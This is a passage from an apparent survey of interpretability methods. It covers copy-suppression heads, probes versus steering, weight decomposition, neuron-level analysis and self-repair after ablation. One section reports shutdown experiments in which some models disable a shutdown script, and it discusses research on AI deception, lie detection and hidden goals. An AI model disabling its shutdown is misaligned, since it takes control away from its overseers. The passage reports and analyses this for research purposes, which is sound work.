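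$$T_{OV} = W_U W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E), \qquad T_{QK} = W_U W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, and $\text{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP layer, which alters each token's vector before the head reads it. $T_{OV}$ is the kind of table that Elhage and colleagues used to find copying heads. Each column belongs to one attended token, and the diagonal entry is the change to that token's own score. For 84.70 percent of the vocabulary, this entry was among the ten most negative of roughly 50,000 in its column. In $T_{QK}$, each row stands for a token that the model is about to predict. The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72 percent of tokens, so when the model is about to predict "love", the head gives its highest attention score to an earlier "love".

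GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so the head might simply attend between identical tokens. To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced the query-side vector that predicts the token with the token's own vector, and the diagonal stood out much less. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24 percent of cases.

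Then they tested the reading by ablation. They removed everything the head does except the proposed mechanism: it could only lower the score of a token it attended to, and only when that token was among the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. With $D$ for the average change in the model's predictions (measured as KL divergence), the share of the head's effect that survived was

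$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{mechanism kept}}}{D_{\text{whole head ablated}}} = 76.9\%.$$

Limiting only what the head writes preserved 81.1 percent of the head's effect, and limiting only where it attends preserved 95.2 percent. On the one percent of text where the head matters most, the proposed mechanism accounted for 88.1 percent.

The ablation supports the OV reading more directly than the QK reading. The researchers used the model's predictions at that point, not the QK table, to decide which tokens the head could attend to. A stricter version, which let the head's queries use only the directions that predict tokens, preserved less of the effect. The researchers acknowledge that the simplified setup behind $T_{QK}$ does not fully match how the head works.

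The earlier measurements on the sentences with two names were sound, but they could not show whether the head opposes right answers or repeated words, because the right answer in those sentences is a repeated word. The weight tables cover the whole vocabulary and separate these two explanations. An ablation on varied text could also have separated them, but only if a researcher had thought to sort the results by whether a word repeats.

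### One head on many kinds of text

The same problem of scope arose with a head in an early layer of Haiku. Earlier work at Anthropic had identified it as one of the heads that track line length, which a model needs in order to break lines. Luger and colleagues looked at its attention across ordinary text and found three unrelated behaviors. The head attends from one line break to the previous one, as the earlier work had described. It attends from the second half of a year to the first, since the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776". It also attends between parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

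To check that the three behaviors differ inside the head as well as in the text, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The behaviors formed separate clusters in all three sets. Even a careful ablation would have missed two of the behaviors if it used only line-breaking prompts.

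But the observational account was also incomplete. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in this way, and both the attention patterns and the feature pairs suggested that the head handles them all. When Luger and colleagues ran the same prompt with each year in turn, they found that the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit that was not visible in the individual examples.

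Another head had seemed specific to multiple-choice questions, where it finds the correct answer. On ordinary text, it also appears in sentiment classification and dialogue, with different features each time. These features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together, as if they all meant "this is the relevant part". Luger and colleagues think the head performs one general function, but they are not fully convinced because they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

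### Same-set suppression

The most detailed case in *HeadVis* is a middle-layer head that attends mainly between the names of places, people and teams. In a basketball text, it attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player. In sentences the researchers wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, but not to Modrić, who did. They concluded that the head avoids members of the same set.

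They tested this on 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in one country when one of them is not. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head's attention didn't depend on which country a city is in, this would happen about one time in five.

The QK circuit offers an explanation. For each country, the researchers computed the head's query on a short phrase naming the country, and for each city its key on a short phrase naming the city. They subtracted the average query and the average key, then measured

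$$\cos\left(W_Q\, x_{\text{country}},\; W_K\, x_{\text{city}}\right).$$

The average was −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and +0.01 for a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head applies its two matrices, a country and its own cities had an average cosine similarity of +0.17, so the matrices reverse the sign. The foreign city gets more of the attention because the four domestic cities have low scores and attention shares must sum to one, not because the head specifically favors it.

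The pattern is much harder to see on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places. In others, it attends between places in the same region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues believe they have found part of what the head does with places, but they cannot cleanly separate that part from the rest.

They did explain one odd example, in which the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia. The pair of features that contributed most was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written Zambian features at "a". As in the dispute over attention, a plot of attention over words cannot show this, because the information at a token need not be about that token.

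When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it fell to 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, higher than for Zambia, as predicted, but far below 0.87. Same-set suppression does not explain why attention to "a" is so much higher with Ivory Coast than with most other countries.

These swaps changed the input text rather than a component. Because the new text is an ordinary sentence, the network reaches its internal states on its own, so off-distribution states are mostly not a concern. But a new country name alters every component that reads it, so the swap cannot isolate the Zambian feature as the cause. Isolating it would require keeping the text the same and either removing the feature at "a" or ablating the earlier head that wrote it. The study also measured where the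 head attends, not the model's output, so it is good evidence about the head's QK circuit but does not show how much the output depends on the head.

### Accurate readings that mislead

An accurate account of what a component writes can still give a wrong idea of its role, if later components remove what it wrote. This happens with direct logit attribution, a common way to measure a head's direct effect without intervening. It multiplies the head's output $o$ by the unembedding vectors of two candidate tokens,

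$$(u_1 - u_2)^\top o,$$

to find how far the head favors the first over the second. The calculation assumes that the output survives in the residual stream until the end.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer transformer and found a first-layer head whose output is mostly removed by later heads. The output remained almost unchanged in the residual stream through the second layer. In the third, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7 percent of it. To test whether these heads were reacting to the first-layer head, the researchers hid its output from them. With the output hidden, 91 percent of it remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12 percent in a normal run.

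Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts on which direct logit attribution credits the first head with the model's answer. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". If the head's contribution depended on the prompt, replacing its input with input from unrelated text should have changed it. They tried this with 300 random texts, and the head still appeared to raise "bottom" over "top" by about as much. The same change had a large effect on four other heads with high attributions. The first head's output happens to point toward "bottom", and later heads cancel much of it. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and combining attribution with activation patching.

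An OV table has the same weakness because it also skips the later layers. McDougall and colleagues checked for this by ablating different paths out of the copy-suppression head, and found that most of the head's effect on the model's loss was direct. Without that result, their table would have described only what the head writes.

Weights can also be misread because different layers represent things differently. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, compared what MLP neurons and attention channels write with what later ones read. The two were almost uncorrelated (−0.02) when Oskin described the writer in terms of output tokens and the reader in terms of its own layer. The correlation was +0.28 when Oskin described both in terms of the reader's layer. Oskin also found that a component's write weights alone narrow down what it promotes only to about a seventh of the vocabulary, and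 that the rest depends on when the component is active.

A weight connection may also never carry anything, like the one from the fourth unit added to the three-unit network, which is 0 on every input. The same can happen inside a weight matrix. Written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction $V_c$ and writes one direction $U_c$, a matrix acts on an activation $x$ as

$$Wx = \sum_c U_c\left(V_c^\top x\right).$$

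A piece of the weights adds nothing when the input $x$ has no component along that piece's vector $V_c$. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why a network does not use all its weights on every input. Recording activations on ordinary text shows which pieces the network uses on that text. However, relying on these recordings gives up some of the advantage of studying weights, because a connection that responds only to a rare trigger would also appear unused.

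### Decomposing weights and reading neurons

Bushnaq and colleagues also offer a method for finding the pieces, which they call adversarial parameter decomposition. It splits a model's weight matrices into pieces of the form $U_c V_c^\top$, while a second network estimates how important each piece is for the token being processed, as a number $g_c$ from 0 to 1. During training, the method replaces each matrix with

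$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad m_c \in [g_c, 1],$$

and penalizes any change in the model's predictions. A piece rated 1 has to stay, and one rated 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed. Some of the values $m_c$ are random, and a search picks others to do as much damage as possible.

The search guards against overlooking two pieces that cancel each other. Removing both changes nothing, so a single joint ablation would suggest that neither matters. Removing only one changes the output, so the method requires the predictions to hold under every combination of removals. A precursor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), sampled removals at random and recovered known mechanisms in toy models.

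The 2026 version decomposes a language model with 67 million parameters, using about 205 pieces per token out of some 10,000 that are ever active. Many pieces in the attention layers span several heads, so tables that treat each head separately may divide a computation in the wrong place. The decomposition is only partly robust to adversarial removals. After 20 steps of searching for the most harmful removals, the predictions had shifted by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 160 steps by 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but a piece that looks unneeded after a weak search may still matter under a stronger one. The method interprets weights, but it uses ablation to test which interpretations to accept.

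Work on single neurons has moved in the same direction. For years, researchers avoided analyzing single neurons because one neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that neurons are mostly understandable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron outputs instead of what activates it. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds to both a question about a password cracker and one about a Gospel, and in both cases it raises the score of "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

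Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also relied on ablation. In a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero at each step raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. They then ablated single neurons and substituted activity simulated from written descriptions of them. Where a neuron was highly active, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a simulation could repair. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but their number rose about twentyfold, so a full explanation of one prediction has more parts in a larger model.

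Oskin tested his interpretations of the weights by adding to the model as well as deleting from it. Using only the weights, he worked out what an unused neuron would need to read and write to hold an association the model lacked. Adding this association moved the target token from rank 578 to rank 1 and raised the loss on other text by 0.25%. This is strong evidence that he interpreted the weights correctly at that point in the network, though not that the model stores its own associations in the same way.

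In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 neurons with high attribution scores, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". They then steered each group by scaling its activations. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the way their labels suggested. For example, when they suppressed "Texas", the model named the capital of a different state. Steering the "state" group left the top answer unchanged. Its label may be wrong, or other neurons may perform the same function. The group's description is consistent with both explanations.

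## The view that the claim determines which evidence counts

Many conflicts between a probe and an intervention disappear if the two are evidence for different claims. Suppose a probe predicts refusal almost perfectly, but steering with the probe's direction doesn't change how often the model refuses. Pearl's causal ladder separates the claim that the direction predicts refusal, which is true, from the claim that changing the activations along it changes refusal, which is false, at least at the strengths tried. A third claim is that the model uses this direction to decide whether to refuse. If so, activations must vary along the direction on ordinary prompts, which we can test by observation, and later layers must respond to it, which we can test by intervention or weight analysis.

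Researchers who apply the ladder to interpretability mostly want to know what a model uses, so they usually favor intervention evidence. On the view that the claim determines which evidence counts, neither kind of evidence ranks above the other. A developer who only wants a warning before the model refuses needs the claim that the probe predicts refusal, so a failed steering experiment is no reason to give up the probe.

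### Why the best detector can be a poor steering direction

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call the gap between the first two claims the predict/control discrepancy: the best vector for predicting a behavior differs from the best vector for steering it. One reason is that a probe can use anything that correlates with the property, including noise. An activation with two coordinates is enough to show this. Let $y$ be 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, equally often, and let

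$$h_1 = 4y + 2u + v, \qquad h_2 = u,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The average activations with and without the concept differ by $\Delta\mu = (4, 0)$. The best linear probe also takes account of the noise, through its covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -8 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

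This probe gives $h_2$ twice the weight of $h_1$, although $h_2$ alone carries no information about the concept. It does so because subtracting $2h_2$ from $h_1$ cancels the shared noise $u$, leaving $4y + v$.

The effect of steering depends on which combination of the coordinates the later layers read. The table compares the two directions as probes and then as steering vectors of length 1, for two possible networks.

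| Direction | Accuracy as a probe | Effect if later layers read $h_1$ | Effect if later layers read $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, $(1, 0)$ | 81.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best probe, $(1, -2)/\sqrt{5}$ | 97.7% | 0.45 | 2.24 |

The better detector has less than half the steering effect in the first network and more than twice the effect in the second. The activations at this layer are identical in both networks, so a researcher could not use any probe trained on them to determine which case applies.

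Real models seem to resemble the first network more often. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

which runs from a noise-adjusted probe at small $\lambda$ to the mean difference at large $\lambda$. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction could win just by pushing harder. For truthfulness and sentiment, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probe was never the best steering direction, and steering favored directions closer to the mean difference. A sweep over layers gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact optimum was less stable. For sentiment, a direction between the two ends steered 27 to 56 percent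 better than the mean difference, but the advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and steering texts matched.

Directions built from probes can still steer well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions in Llama 3.1 8B. The direction that separated the cases best scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of steering success and caused refusals and repetition. The average of several probes, each trained on a different conflict, scored 0.530. Perhaps averaging removed noise corrections specific to each conflict.

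Wattenberg and Viégas suggest a further cause that is specific to transformers. Suppose a layer adds to each token's vector $t_i$ a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, giving $t_i + At_{i-1}$. If $v$ is the direction for toxic content, the stream then has two such directions, $v$ for the current token and $Av$ for the previous one. A probe trained only on the last word of each prompt, usually a harmless function word, may learn $Av$ alone. Subtracting $Av$ then leaves the current token's toxicity in place, which may matter more for the next word. The most effective change would subtract some of both, in proportions that only experiments would reveal. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a plausible mechanism, without evidence that it occurs in a real model.

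### A model that counts objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the gap between decodability and causality in both directions within one network. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black squares and rectangles. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the patches, and the model computes its answer from this token.

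One experiment used an image with a square and a rectangle, and a copy without the rectangle. In the middle layers, patching the square's activation from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. The square is the same in both images, so its token must have carried something about the rest of the scene. Yet linear probes on object tokens in those layers recovered the count poorly. In the last layers, probes on object tokens were over 90 percent accurate, but patching those tokens had no effect. Probes on the CLS token passed 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only near the last layers.

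Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens to the CLS token. A patched CLS token would then receive more information from the unpatched object tokens, which could override the patch. By the last layers this transfer is over, so information in the object tokens no longer affects the output.

The two methods tested different things, which makes the middle-layer result less paradoxical. The probe tested for the exact count, while patching moved everything the token held. A token could hold a partial cue, such as the presence of other objects, that changes the answer without specifying the count. Consistent with this, when the source image had three objects and the target had only the rectangle, patching the rectangle's token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The study covers one small model and artificial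 images, with 20 image pairs for patching, so it shows that these mismatches can occur but not how common they are.

### Features that detect and features that produce

SAE features raise the same problem, because researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it and then steer with it as if the name also described its effect. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure what activates a feature separately from what it does to the output. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its direction would promote if it passed straight to the output. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how far a token from the list rises in rank and probability.

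One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B activates on the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately has no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produces fluent sentences about hair. Across 6,800 sampled features in two Gemma models, few scored high on both. Early layers had mostly input features and late layers mostly output features, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

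Selecting features with high output scores improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark that rates how well steered text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had previously scored 0.191. Those with an output score of at least 0.1 reached 0.546. Some of this gain came from differences in the test setup, since Arad and colleagues got 0.293 without selection. Relative to no selection, selecting features raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31, less than the two- to threefold gain they report. The output score is itself a small steering experiment, so it unsurprisingly predicts steering better than activation does.

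Later studies disagree about how much observation helps in choosing features. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and scored each by how accurately written descriptions of its features predict when they activate. In about 65 percent of pairs, the SAE with the higher score also steered better, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When they kept only the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved, but the association between score and steering disappeared. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing features by activation statistics alone gives suboptimal steering.

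*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched features to topic tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Features chosen this way steered toward their labels surprisingly well, even without a filter for output effects. Poor labels may therefore explain part of the earlier failure, but a good label only makes a steering effect more likely and doesn't prove there is one.

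### Three levels of evidence

Vansh Gupta, Peter Nutter and colleagues apply the same principle to research on deception, self-preservation and other human-like misbehavior in AI. Their 2026 paper is also titled *Position*, like the one by Joshi and colleagues, but is a separate work. They distinguish three levels of evidence by what a result allows researchers to claim:

- Behavioral evidence shows what a model does: in a given setting, and by a given method of scoring, a behavior occurs at a certain rate.
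- Functional evidence shows what the behavior leads to: in a realistic context, it reliably has some consequence that matters for safety, such as misleading people. If the effect is on people, the study normally has to include people and cannot rely only on an AI judge.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behavior happens. It requires interventions and tests of rival explanations. The cause may be inside the model, but it may also be a prompt or a training signal.

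They call the levels relative to the claim because no level is a precondition for another. A researcher can establish a narrow mechanism without showing that it does any harm, or document a harmful effect without knowing its cause. Different decisions need different levels. Behavioral evidence can justify monitoring a model or disclosing a problem, functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting the model's use, and causal-mechanistic evidence is appropriate when a safety argument must hold in new conditions. On the predict/control gap, Vansh Gupta and colleagues hold that failed steering weakens claims about mechanism but doesn't refute a feature's value for detection.

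The scheme works best for claims about whole behaviors and does not clearly cover probes that predict a behavior without explaining it. The third level also combines two claims that the wider position keeps separate. Its main example is a well-known study that removed one direction from several chat models. The models then stopped refusing harmful requests but kept their general abilities. This is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal, but not that the models normally use it to refuse.

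Shutdown experiments show why the levels matter. In one, a model working through math problems learns that it will be shut down after it requests the next problem, and some models disable the shutdown script. The behavioral claim that they do so is correct. Some researchers took the behavior as a sign of self-preservation, which is a causal claim. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, the model appeared confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The team changed the prompt to state that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied, according to the original posting of their essay on pragmatic interpretability.

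### Judging a method by its usefulness

The essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, appeared in December 2025. The team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks, partly because self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. They now choose a practical goal, such as detecting lies in future models, and a proxy task they can measure on current models. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and steering, and keep whatever works. On this approach, a method can succeed without showing how the model itself works, as when a probe raises accurate alarms though steering along its direction has no effect, or a steering vector suppresses a behavior though the model never uses that direction itself.

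Their case for proxy tasks comes from their own work on SAEs. For much of 2024 they judged SAEs by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed a model's activations, and they improved those measures without learning whether SAEs were useful. They had expected probes built on SAE features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but when researchers tested this, it was mostly false. SAEs did help find things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, but the team decided to invest less in them.

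Pragmatism in this sense is compatible with understanding. A proxy task can be a prediction that follows from an explanation, such as that removing a certain direction will stop a model from refusing. The team also warns against trusting a proxy too much, because a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions like "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss real strategic deception.

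Joshi and colleagues reply that this problem is deeper than the pragmatists acknowledge. Success on a proxy supports a conclusion about future models only if it rules out other internal explanations under which a model would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. In the two-coordinate example, suppose that on new text the shared noise enters $h_1$ with the opposite sign, so that $h_1 = 4y - 2u + v$. The best probe's score becomes $4y - 4u + v$, and its accuracy falls from 97.7 to 68.6 percent, while $h_1$ alone stays at 81.4 percent. A team that chose its detector by the original benchmark would now have the worse one. If the team had known that the probe relied on $h_2$, which has no connection to the concept, it would have known which correlation to check.

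The pragmatists would keep testing on different data, which catches the failures someone thinks to test for. Joshi and colleagues want conditions that establish in advance what a method will recover, but these are hard to meet. One of their examples is an SAE variant that provably recovers concepts such as sentiment and topic if the two vary independently in the training examples. If they always change together, the method cannot separate them. Nobody yet knows how to confirm that such conditions hold for a concept like deception in a large model. Joshi and colleagues are right that success on a proxy alone doesn't show how far a result generalizes, but they offer little that a developer could use today in place of further tests.

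### Whether separating the claims settles a conflict

Separating the claims settles some disputes. BERT's last layer encodes phrase boundaries but barely uses them to predict words, and both statements can be true at once. Similarly, if a deception probe fires on harmless sarcasm, that counts against it as a detector, regardless of what steering along its direction does.

Other disputes are about a single claim. Zero ablation and mean ablation are both interventions, yet they can give different answers about whether a model needs a component. When ablating a head has no effect, the model may not use that head, or another head may have taken over. Both explanations are claims about mechanism, so classifying them that way doesn't help anyone choose between them. Claims about mechanism draw on both observational and intervention evidence, so the original conflict returns whenever the two point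 to different mechanisms.

This view can also give researchers an excuse when an experiment fails. A researcher who claims to have found a "deception direction" but then fails to steer a model with it can always say that they found a detector instead. Vansh Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers declare the intended level of evidence at the start and specify what result would refute a proposed mechanism. The failed experiment would then still count against the original claim.

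A useful distinction should also help predict where detection and control will diverge, and some recent work does this by measuring what later layers respond to. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how well a concept can be read from a layer through the model's own unembedding. This measure requires no intervention, and across 24 groups of concepts it predicted where steering with the mean difference would work. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) trained probes only on directions that affect the output when changed. Median accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 percent, while steering improved by a median of 17 percent in Llama and 118 percent in Gemma.

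Cruder measures have failed. In medical tasks, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence on a case and the effect of steering on it ($r = -0.002$). In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested the angle between the direction that detects a behaviour and the direction that controls it. Gemma 2 2B often invents answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", although a probe on its activations separates invented places from real ones perfectly. Adding the mean difference between the two sets of activations made the model refuse less often and invent more. The direction that did produce refusals lay about 83 degrees from one of their detectors. This does not by itself explain the failure, because a comparable measurement also gave an angle close to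 90 degrees for an output format that they could steer easily. Two directions that each separated real from invented places almost perfectly were also about 83 degrees apart, so the angle depends partly on which detector a researcher builds.

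## Whether a failed ablation shows that a component is unused

An attention head may write strongly toward the right answer, yet the model may answer almost as well after a researcher ablates it. Researchers who rely on interventions will call the head dispensable, while those who give weight to what a component writes on ordinary inputs will say that the head matters and the ablation failed to show this. Settling the disagreement requires finding out what the rest of the network did after the ablation.

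### How a loss can disappear

An ablation tests whether the output would have been different without a component. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from philosophy to show why removing a genuine cause can leave the outcome unchanged. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The three-unit network, in which either of two units is enough to turn on the output, has the same structure.

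In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. If Suzy's rock were removed, the bottle would still break, because Billy's rock would hit it.

Self-repair in a transformer resembles preemption. After an ablation, later components receive a changed residual stream, and some of them raise the answer's logit more, or lower it less, than before. These changes can offset much of the ablation's direct effect.

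*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, gives the accounting for a single head:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score. A researcher replaces its output with output from unrelated text, which adds about nothing, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −0.5. If nothing else reacted, the score would fall by 0.5. It falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. A ranking by ablation would credit this head with two fifths of what it writes.

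### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented case is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose the right name in the sentences about John and Mary, a task known as indirect object identification. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin between the right name's score and the other name's fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined contribution of eight other heads, labelled backup name movers in earlier work, rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

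To check whether this rise had kept the margin up, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while holding the eight backups at their values from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, less than the rise of 1.11, perhaps because other components reacted to the freezing. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals did in total.

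The name movers therefore matter far more in the intact model than one would infer from a drop of 0.28. The word "backup" is slightly misleading, though, because the backup heads already contribute 0.57 before any ablation, and Rushing and Nanda report that some of them move names on more general text.

### The Hydra effect and two kinds of compensation

Self-repair also occurs when a researcher removes a whole attention layer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. In their 7-billion-parameter model, ablating attention layer 18 on a factual prompt made attention layer 20 contribute more. To measure compensation in general, they added up the changes in the direct effects of everything downstream of the ablated layer $m$:

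$$\text{CE} = \sum_{l\ \text{after}\ m} \left[\text{DE}_{\text{ablated}}(l) - \text{DE}_{\text{intact}}(l)\right].$$

Over 1,209 factual prompts, compensation in the middle layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The compensation was also fairly regular, and at layer 23 of 32 a straight-line fit to the removed layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of its variance. This model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation for compensation, as researchers had suspected it might be.

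Part of the compensation came from attention layers that wrote more, and part came from late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's score but lowered it less after the ablation. A null result means something different in each case. McGrath and colleagues contrast erasure, in which a later component cancels what an earlier one writes, with a true backup, which writes nothing while the earlier component is intact and supplies the same value when it is missing.

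Ablating the earlier component has no effect under either erasure or a true backup. Under erasure, this null result is accurate, since the component makes no net contribution to the intact network. With a true backup, the null result is misleading because the earlier component supplies the intact network's entire output.

Real models do both. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the two in GPT-2 XL by ablating the ten heads that contributed most to copying the right name. The rest of the network made up for 0.97 of the lost margin. Copy-suppression heads contributed 0.32 of that 0.97 by suppressing the name less, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and the final rescaling of the residual stream contributed 0.14.

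They also ran the experiment on six Pythia models, a family trained on the same data in the same order. They removed a contribution of roughly 0.8 from each, then repeated the ablation while holding the responding heads at their original values. Four of the six models show the range:

| Model size | Contribution removed | Loss in margin | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and copy-suppression heads held |
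|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, holding the other heads fixed during the ablation recovers nearly all of the missing contribution. Without that control, the ablated heads appear to hurt the answer slightly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of the loss reached the output even when the other heads were free to change, partly because its copy-suppression heads had little suppression to release (0.2, against 1.1 in the smallest model). These results come from template sentences on one task, but they give a reason not to assume that a null result in a small model also holds in a large one.

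### Rescaling and opposing neurons

Some self-repair requires no head or neuron to change at all. Before the unembedding, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with nothing after it except this step, Rushing and Nanda derive

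$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If $S$ changes by only about 2%, ablating the head can lower the score by about 0.2, as in the earlier example, without any other component reacting. For instance, if the right token's score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the score by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$.

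On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, zero ablation reduced $S$ every time, mean ablation 99 percent of the time, and resample ablation 91 percent of the time. Across several models, rescaling made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

MLP neurons that normally counteract a head also contributed to self-repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Rushing and Nanda checked in Pythia-160M whether the same neurons did this each time, and found that the neurons varied a good deal between prompts. The amount of repair also varied, and for some heads the direct effect barely predicted how much an ablation would hurt performance. They concluded that self-repair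 is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Ablation as a dose

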